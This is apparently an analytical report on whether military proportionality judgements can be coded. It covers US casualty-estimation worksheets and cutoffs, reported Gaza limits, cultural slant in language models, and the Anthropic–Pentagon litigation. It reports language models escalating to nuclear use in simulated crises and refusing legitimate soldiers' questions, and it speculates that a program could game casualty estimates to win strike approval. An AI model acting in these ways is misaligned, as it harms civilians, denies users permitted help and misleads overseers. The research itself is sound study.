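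This answers the point about mind-reading well, but the engineer still has much to decide. A fighter with a broken arm may raise only one hand. Four men may raise their hands while a fifth, behind them, keeps firing. The protocol also protects people whom an attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight, so an army cannot excuse an attack by saying that its drone did not check. Someone must decide how many seconds of checking are enough, and each extra second also helps an enemy who is only pretending.

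Surrender is still one of the easier concepts to specify, because people signal it with gestures, whereas no such signal marks the point at which civilian deaths become "excessive".

### A fighter's status can change in seconds

Lawyers use the term *hors de combat*, French for "out of combat", for people who have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become too badly hurt to fight. A wound alone does not give a soldier this status, so one who keeps shooting with a shattered leg remains a lawful target until he stops or passes out.

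Suppose a drone picks out a rifleman and dives. Three seconds later a mortar shell knocks him unconscious, and two seconds after that the drone hits him. The picture that justified the attack was accurate when the drone dived, but it was five seconds old when the drone hit. To spare him, the software would have to keep checking until the last moment and tell an unconscious man from one lying down to aim.

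The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded enemy screaming, but a fast-jet pilot cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the same reasoning to weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting limit what they can reasonably be expected to detect. The comparison is imperfect because a weapon's camera, unlike a pilot's eyesight, is a design choice. If a poor camera reduced an army's duties, the army could save money and gain more freedom to fire. The duty to take feasible precautions counters this incentive, but it doesn't specify how good a camera a state must buy.

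*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) goes further and argues that a soldier's status depends on both sides' capabilities. In one of its cases, set in the Gulf War, tanks meet Iraqi foot soldiers in open desert. The Iraqis have only rifles and, as far as the crews can tell, no radio, so they can't hurt the tanks or call on anyone who could. Umbrello and Wood argue that these men are out of combat, although they are healthy and armed. The crews may capture them, disarm them or drive on, but may not simply kill them. If friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same Iraqis are lawful targets again because they could kill the infantry. Similarly, a drone that may attack a group of fighters when it is protecting commandos on the ground might have to spare them when it is flying alone.

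This stretches the usual reading of the law, under which artillery may fire on soldiers who can't fire back. The riflemen might also fight other opponents later. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to a similar objection about a train carrying tanks and crews far from the front. They reply that the law is not fully coherent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks.

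Umbrello and Wood's practical conclusion is easier to accept. They reject any single test for all autonomous weapons and want commanders to be able to change a weapon's standard quickly, because the status of enemy fighters can change quickly too. During a battle for a city, the fighters threaten civilians even when they can't threaten the attacking army, but once the city has fallen, many of those fighters may count as being in the victor's power. Districts can change hands daily.

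### Protecting soldiers or protecting civilians

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for American forces, asks commanders to balance the risks to the mission, their own forces and civilians. Reducing one risk often increases another. For example, most of a bomb's fragments fly forward, so planners may recommend an approach that sends them away from nearby homes. That route may take the crew over enemy missiles. Under the instruction, the crew may then ignore the recommendation, change weapons or call off the attack, depending on command policy, the rules of engagement and the sensitivity of the target.

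A person can make that choice without stating how much danger to a crew is worth accepting to save one civilian, but a programmer has to state it as a number or a ranking. Removing the crew makes this choice easier, because a drone can take the dangerous route. But if a platoon under fire is waiting for the drone, soldiers may die during the ten minutes spent finding a safer approach. By its own terms, the instruction does not limit the right of self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy, so it gives the programmer the least guidance when the two values conflict most.

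### Why proportionality has no formula

If *H* stands for the expected civilian harm and *A* for the expected military advantage, the simplest way to code proportionality is to block the attack when:

*H* > *k* × *A*

Here *k* is the number of civilian deaths that the programmer considers acceptable for each unit of advantage. *H* can be measured roughly in deaths, if one ignores injuries and destroyed homes, but *A* has no unit. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, points out that no table sets the acceptable number of civilian casualties at two for a tank or five for a command post.

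An army could measure advantage by how many of its own soldiers an attack is likely to save. Both sides of the formula would then be counted in lives, but *k* would become the number of foreign civilians who may die to save one soldier, which is a moral judgement that no measurement can supply. For many attacks, the number of soldiers saved can also be estimated only through a long chain of guesses. Destroying a bridge, for example, may be worth a great deal just before enemy reserves cross it but very little afterwards, and a drone would need information about both sides' plans to tell the difference.

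Some comparisons are possible even without a shared unit. Almost anyone would call 100 civilian deaths excessive for killing one sentry, and few would call one death excessive if the attack stopped a rocket battery from firing on a city. A programmer could write both judgments into the software as fixed limits. But in the wide range of cases between them, two careful officers may disagree without either having made a mistake.

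### How American forces estimate civilian casualties

Armed forces use numbers anyway, mostly for *H*. American planners follow a procedure with up to five levels:

1. Draw a hazard area around the target, large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the arsenal, and look for civilians, homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it.
2. Redraw the area for precision-guided weapons.
3. Redraw it for the particular warhead and fuse.
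4. Allow for how well nearby buildings resist blast, and normally set the bomb to explode underground or inside the target.
5. If civilian objects are still inside the area, estimate the casualties.

Planners can usually stop as soon as a level leaves no civilian object in the hazard area. Some danger remains outside that area. At the first three levels, its edge is the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

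At the fifth level, planners calculate the casualties for each building or outdoor area affected:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 0.25 for people indoors in the outer half of the hazard area and 1 for everyone else. An invented block of flats has 15,000 square feet of floor space, 40% of it (6,000 square feet) in that outer half. One person per 1,000 square feet is at home by day, and four are at night. Multiplying area, density and casualty factor gives an estimate of 6 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.5 casualties by day, which planners round up to two, and 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 at night. If the limit is three, they mark the target "Day attack only".

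The calculation makes planners look for civilians and reconsider the weapon, the fuse and the time of day, which can save lives. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that it does not cover passing cars, people walking down the street, weapons that malfunction or secondary explosions, among other things. They warn against presenting the result as a precise casualty count. They add in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, an error that an estimate based on blast and population density cannot detect.

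The result also depends on who counts as a civilian. In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon classed as non-combatants people who provide support services to an armed group without joining it or taking a direct part in the fighting. An army that counted the group's cooks and cleaners as fighters would get a lower estimate of civilian harm for the same building.

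### The American casualty threshold

For years American forces compared this estimate with a limit called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. Defense Daily traces the limit to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, when a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car. Peter Gersten, an air force officer who was involved, says the four people around Omar were known bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida ruled that nobody could prove it, and Omar drove away. Senior officers then wanted a limit agreed in advance. If the president had accepted six deaths and the crew could see four people, the lawyers would have no reason to object.

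If the estimate exceeded the cutoff, the defence secretary or the president had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that power. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the number was a way of deciding "who can approve the attack". It did not determine whether the attack was lawful, since a strike could be disproportionate below the cutoff or lawful above it.

The values were normally secret, but some became public through leaks, investigations and interviews.

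| Campaign | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 |
| Islamic State in Iraq, March 2015 | 0 |
| Islamic State in Iraq, 2016 | 5 |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 |

The cutoff could also vary with the target. Gersten recalls a cutoff of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) attributes the regional differences to politics, since civilian deaths in Afghanistan damaged relations with a friendly government, while the Pentagon saw Islamic State as a greater threat. Similar families near similar targets therefore had different protection depending on the war. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links that year's looser limits to a new strategy focused on retaking cities.

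A cutoff of zero civilian deaths was much stricter than the law, which accepts some. It expressed a national preference, and the Department of Defense has said that its measures to protect civilians "promote our values". David Deptula, a retired general, objects that a zero cutoff backfires because it prolongs the war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A former official objected for a different reason, telling BuzzFeed News that fighters who hear about such a cutoff will never travel "without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back".

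Supporters of the cutoff thought it made commanders consider the people on the ground. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the cutoff was lower. He may be right, but armies also tend to set lower cutoffs in less intense campaigns, so comparing campaigns can't show how much the lower cutoff helped.

The approval step may have had less effect than it appears to. Gersten says he sometimes asked for a limit of about 15, and that the general in charge, Lloyd Austin, always told him to do what he thought best. A partly declassified American report, described in The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?*, found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes was not a major factor in the increase in civilian casualties between 2015 and 2017. Those commanders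 may have judged as well as their superiors, or their superiors may rarely have refused requests.

The Pentagon dropped the cutoff in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. But the syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued in August for their course on collateral damage still includes the casualty estimation worksheet. American planners therefore still estimate casualties, but they no longer have a standard cutoff to compare the estimate with.

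### The reported Israeli limits in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published claims by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter marked by Lavender, an AI system that helped identify suspected militants, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Earlier limits had usually been much lower.

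The Israeli military rejected +972's account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets. It also said that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, and do not carry out strikes in which the harm would be excessive. It told the *New York Times* that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but that its forces had followed the law.

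Much of this evidence comes from people outsiders can't question, though two separate investigations both reported a figure of about 20. The claims and the reply are partly compatible, because an army can set a ceiling and still assess every strike below it, so the dispute is about how much assessment took place. An officer with dozens of targets to approve could easily start treating "below 20" as "proportionate", which the law does not allow.

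### Two strikes with the same expected deaths

Even if everyone agreed on the facts and on a limit, they would still have to choose what the limit applies to. Suppose a commander can destroy a rocket launcher in one of two ways. Strike A will certainly kill two civilians. Strike B has a 10% chance of killing 20 and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is each outcome's probability multiplied by its deaths:

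Strike A: 1 × 2 = 2

Strike B: 0.1 × 20 = 2

A limit of three expected deaths allows both strikes. Other rules separate them.

| Rule | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| At most three expected deaths | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most a 5% chance of more than ten deaths | Allowed | Blocked |
| At most a 50% chance that any civilian dies | Blocked | Allowed |

Each of these rules has decent reasons behind it. The first is meant to keep total deaths low over a long war, whatever happens in a single strike. The second guards against disasters. An army that carried out ten strikes like B would have about a 65% chance of killing 20 people at least once, which can destroy a village or turn a country against the army. The third is based on the view that knowingly killing two people is worse than exposing 20 people to a danger they will probably all survive.

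Neither arithmetic nor the word "excessive" determines which of these reasons should prevail. A country fighting with the permission of a friendly government might choose the second rule because one disaster could end that permission. A country under heavy rocket fire might choose the first because it allows the most options. Each choice reflects what the country fears most, and the people near the launcher bear the consequences.

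Rules also have gaps that their authors may not notice. A strike with a 4% chance of killing 50 people also has two expected deaths, and it satisfies both of the first two rules. The rule intended to prevent disasters would therefore block a 10% chance of 20 deaths but allow a smaller chance of 50. A programmer could add a third condition, but then someone would have to choose another number. The American worksheet avoids this problem only because it produces a single casualty figure for a given time of day, so it can't distinguish strike A from strike B.

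### Situations nobody foresaw

On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

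Nothing suggests that the general had the wrong values. A machine with perfect values and the same information would probably have approved the strike too. The American estimate explicitly leaves out secondary explosions because planners can't predict them consistently.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper about robots in general, distinguish uncertainties from unknowns. A designer who knows that a building may be full of people can estimate how likely that is. A designer who has never thought of an enemy packing an occupied house with explosives has nothing to estimate. Machines can also create surprises of their own. Zampaglione and colleagues warn that a network of military AI systems may develop behaviour that nobody programmed, such as a corrupted goal that leads to inaccurate targeting.

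Making a weapon stop when it meets something unfamiliar would help when a drone encounters a religious procession for the first time. This precaution would not have helped in Mosul, because the scene looked like an ordinary building with two snipers in it.

### When the measurement drifts away from the value

Software can't detect "taking part in the fighting" directly, so designers choose something measurable to stand in for it, such as holding a rifle. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical drone that reliably recognises uniforms but sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. A commander could send it into an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians work, or bomb the building and kill everyone inside. The example assumes that the attack's military value would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The drone would probably shoot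 three to five civilians by mistake, and the article concludes that the commander would have to choose it because it would do less harm than bombing.

Some readers will object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally while the drone aims at them. The article answers that the law of distinction governs attacks, that the commander is attacking the headquarters with either weapon, and that a bomb can't tell one person from another. If the error rates are right, the cleaners are safer with the drone.

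But the error rates depend on where the drone operates. In a war between uniformed armies, holding a rifle is a fairly good sign that someone is a fighter. In a civil war or a failed state, shopkeepers and farmers may carry rifles for protection, and fighters who know about the drone may hide theirs. The same software would be less reliable there because carrying a rifle has much less to do with fighting. The article suggests that in such places a weapon should not fire on people until they use their own weapons, which would protect the shopkeepers and farmers but miss lookouts and people planting bombs.

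The casualty estimate can drift in the same way. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose American targets in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures and that the Pentagon had not compared predicted deaths with actual ones in more than 20 years. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one tool on civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, a researcher who studied civilian casualties for the American military, strongly disagreed, because the predicted and actual results he had seen differed.

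A limit also gives people a reason to lower the estimate. Often this helps civilians, as when planners move an attack from night to day. But the instruction lets analysts base the estimate on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and notes that assuming a stronger building may produce a lower figure. Analysts have to record their assumptions, so a choice made to get under the limit is easier to find later. A program that had learned to get strikes approved might find such choices faster than any analyst, with nothing to keep it from making them.

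### Values that change after the design is fixed

Weapons can stay in service for decades. A munition designed in 2003 with a built-in limit of 30 civilian deaths would still have been fairly new in 2015, when American forces were fighting Islamic State with a limit of zero. It would have followed its specification exactly while allowing strikes its owners no longer wanted.

Designers can respond by making the limit easy to change, but then it is hard to tell a real change in a nation's values from a reaction to fear. If the *New York Times* is right, Israel loosened its limits within hours of a terrible attack. Some would say the attack changed what was at stake, so the limits had to change too. Others would say a country writes limits down in calm times so that they hold after such an attack. Both views are reasonable, and an engineer who decides how many people must approve a change and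 how soon it takes effect is partly choosing between them.

van Lier and colleagues think that designers should stop hoping for perfect agreement between machines and human values, since values change and no code captures all their exceptions. They propose accepting some failures if the remaining risk is limited and justified and if people can revise their assessment of it. This is sensible advice for a household robot, whose owner benefits from it and can send it back. It is harder to apply to a weapon, because the people most at risk are not the ones who decide whether the risk is justified.

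### Could anyone ever code this judgement?

Some officers and ethicists believe that no program will ever be able to judge proportionality. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to the judgement, such as a rumour of peace talks, the mood of a town or a plan that only a few generals know about. Gersten makes a version of this argument against the American cutoff, saying that a number leaves out the confusion and timing of combat, which commanders spend their careers learning to handle. *What are the core military values*, a British training page for developers of military AI, adds that people must still ask whether a lawful action is the right one.

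Responsibility is another reason. A commander who approves a strike that kills children can be asked why, and may have to live with the answer. If a machine chooses the strike by following a formula, it can't regret the deaths, and the people who programmed it may have retired by then.

The usual reply is that human judgement is worse in practice than in theory. In 2020 Daniel Statman and colleagues published an experiment that gave proportionality decisions to military officers and to experts in law and ethics. The answers varied so much that the researchers called the principle an unreliable protection for civilians. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are much like anyone else's. People also get the facts wrong. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes how American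 forces bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, killing 42 staff and patients, and killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul in 2021. These cases are better evidence about identification than about proportionality, because nobody decided to bomb the hospital after weighing the patients' lives.

Another advantage of a written rule is that people can debate it before anyone is killed under it. Lawyers can test it on past strikes, legislators can object to a number, and an ally can refuse to work with it. They can't review an officer's instincts this way in advance. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch similarly valued the American cutoff because it made people discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. This advantage is lost if the rule is secret, as the cutoffs usually were.

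People who think that judgement can't be coded need to do more than list difficult cases. They need to show that experienced commanders who assess the same strike separately tend to agree, that they still agree when they see it again months later, and that they can give good reasons for their decisions where a rule goes wrong. Without this evidence, what they call judgement may be mostly variation between people. The experiment by Statman and colleagues is evidence against their view, although written cases leave out much of what a commander would know in a real war.

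Those who think it can be coded have at least as much to prove. They would have to publish a rule, including its value for *k*, and test it on strikes they had not used to write it, some as strange as the one in Mosul. A panel of commanders and lawyers from several countries would have to judge the same strikes without seeing the rule's answers, and the rule would have to make fewer decisions that the panel considers indefensible. The rule would also have to work with a machine's estimate of military advantage, made during battle. In the tests of Arkin's ethical governor, people supplied that estimate in advance.

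## What values come with commercial language models, and who may set them?

An army that writes its own limit on civilian deaths knows that somebody chose the number. It may not notice the many choices about values already built into a large language model, an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The people who made those choices were mostly thinking about students, office workers and programmers.

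American forces already use these models widely. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI, cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch. Few of them can have used it to choose targets, but a model that summarises intelligence or drafts a commander's options still affects what the commander considers.

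### Where a model's values come from

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. To predict well, the model must learn which acts writers praise, excuse and condemn. At this stage, it will continue whatever text it is given, whether that is a sermon or a call for a massacre.

The company then pays people to compare the model's answers and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If the company tells these raters to mark down anything that helps people destroy things, the model learns to refuse such requests, and it may refuse an army engineer who asks how to bring down a bridge as well as a terrorist. The raters' own views can also affect the model's answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models with American opinion polls and found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned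 towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, while models trained only on text did not.

Companies also write down principles and have a model do some of the rating by judging answers against them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, cites the company's descriptions of this training. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan says the training makes Claude balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

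A usage policy restricts the customer's use of the model without changing the model itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, or enforce its policy there by technical means. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful use, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

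The values a model learns in training can therefore differ from the terms of a contract. If Anthropic deleted a ban from its contract with the Pentagon, Claude would behave exactly as before, including any refusals it had learned. Nor would the contract stop Claude from complying with a Pentagon request that violated the ban.

### Does a model favour some countries?

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models value in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people in one country or a number in another, and fitted a score to each outcome. In their formula, the probability that a model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

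P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies, and Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal averages give a probability of one half. The researchers could then calculate how many lives in one country scored as highly as a given number in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave answers implying that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

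That result would alarm Pentagon officials, but it depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that models' apparent cultural preferences shifted with small changes in the question's format. GPT-4o mostly chose a neutral option when they offered one. The forced choices may still matter for military use, because an officer who tells a model to rank ten targets has also ruled out a neutral answer.

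Buyl and colleagues tested models' values indirectly in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, first released in 2024. They had models from several regions describe thousands of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then rate how favourable each description was. Models from different regions rated the same people differently, and the same model's ratings changed with the language. A French and an American officer who asked the same model about a foreign minister in their own languages could therefore get different assessments.

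*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared the survey answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country would, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries.

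For the remaining 19% to 29% of countries, the instruction did not help. The survey covers subjects such as religion, trust and national pride, so a close match with Sweden does not mean that a model would share Swedish views on bombing a bridge. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the older results are better evidence that models can have a cultural slant than of the slant of any model on sale in late 2026.

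### Models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of imaginary nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an action, and then chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

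At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or chose any of the available concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. A planner who had tested it only without a deadline would have badly misjudged its behavior.

In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published a benchmark that tests the foreign-policy advice models give rather than how they play a game. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers tested seven models on them, varying the countries involved. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The developer's nationality does not explain the split, since Qwen2 is Chinese while Gemini and Llama are American.

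The models also varied their advice by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. This could reflect how the training text describes those countries' behaviour, rather than a judgement about how they should behave. Either way, British commanders would receive more aggressive advice than Russian commanders in the same position. A ministry that changed suppliers might also unintentionally change the advice its officers receive.

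This research goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), in which eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, interacted over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms even in the scenario that began peacefully. The version without safety training was the most erratic, and justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it". This is some evidence that the later stages of training restrain a model, though models with such training also used nuclear weapons in Payne's games.

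Few of these studies compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared OpenAI's models with 214 national security experts who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts but could be more aggressive. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so a military staff could not count on such an instruction to make the advice more cautious.

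These studies don't show what a model would recommend in a real crisis. A model may respond as if the exercise were fiction, where nuclear crises rarely end quickly and peacefully. Less escalation isn't always better either, since a model that always advised restraint would give an invaded country bad advice. Still, the studies give an army good reason to test a model on the decisions it will support, under deadlines and with the real countries named, before relying on it.

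### When a model refuses

A model may also decline to help. FitzGerald and colleagues (2026) had veterans of the US Army and special forces write questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, then put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%, and the highest rate of evasive answers was 21.3%. These are extremes rather than typical rates, and the study comes from EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for soldiers and gains if general-purpose models look unsuitable. But high refusal rates fit the way companies train models for the public, since a question about explosives looks much the same whoever asks it.

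The courts considered a civilian example from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. The D.C. Circuit counted it against Anthropic that its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing government work.

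A refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, for example when a medic asks about nerve agents, but the medic can at least see the refusal and knows to look elsewhere. An officer may never notice that a model consistently ranks one kind of option last.

### "Any lawful use"

American agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The January 2026 strategy extended this demand to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

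Amodei justified the ban on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He justified the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a standard of "lawful" use would permit too much. Better models could remove his objection to weapons but would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

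Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the two threats imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

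Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing business with it. The company received the formal designations on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment two days earlier, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

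The department also complained that, during an operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude. Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere in a war. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about whether the operation was moral or whether the software would work.

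### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that Hegseth designated the company under two statutes. Challenges to the two designations went to different courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
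| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Freedom of speech | The government punished criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott struck down | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

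In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. She reasoned that a company arguing openly over a contract, however stubbornly, is not a saboteur. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Claude does not change once the military has installed it and that Anthropic cannot access it there. The government then argued that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin found no basis for that fear either, and noted that many other suppliers could do the same.

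The Washington majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, started from Anthropic's own statements that it builds restrictions into Claude. A restriction trained into a model can cause a failure even if the company has no remote access to it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing the two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

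The wording of the laws partly explains why the courts disagreed. An American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But both laws refer to sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and the wording can't explain why one court found retaliation for speech and the other did not.

Each ruling has a weak point. The majority's worry about hidden restrictions applies to every large model, including Claude's replacements. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers themselves called AI models too enormous and opaque to evaluate like hardware. Lin's evidence that Anthropic can't reach an installed model does not address the worry about what the company trained into it beforehand. The Pentagon tests each version before use, which would catch some unwanted refusals, but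 tests cannot cover every situation in a war.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington panel, or the full court, to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors.

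### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to put AI on the department's classified networks for "lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The full contracts are not public, but OpenAI has published part of its terms, and Fudan University summarises press reports about Google's terms.

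| Supplier | Permitted use | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms refused) | Everything except two bans | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Model may not direct them where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance | Contract; own safety software and cleared staff |
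| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for mass surveillance | No veto over lawful decisions |

OpenAI and Google appear to have kept Anthropic's limits, but their wording restricts the government much less. OpenAI's restriction on weapons applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Google's "appropriate" oversight, like the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", leaves open how much human control is needed.

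In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor and had just lost the department's business, so his remark deserves some skepticism. OpenAI runs its models in its own cloud and keeps control of the safety software around them, an arrangement Anthropic lacked. OpenAI may therefore have more practical influence over what its model does, even though it accepted weaker wording.

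The department also benefits from using several suppliers at once. Fudan University notes that this weakens any one company's ability to enforce its policy. If one model refuses a task, a user could turn to another, so the least restrictive supplier's policy would become the effective limit.

### The case for the government

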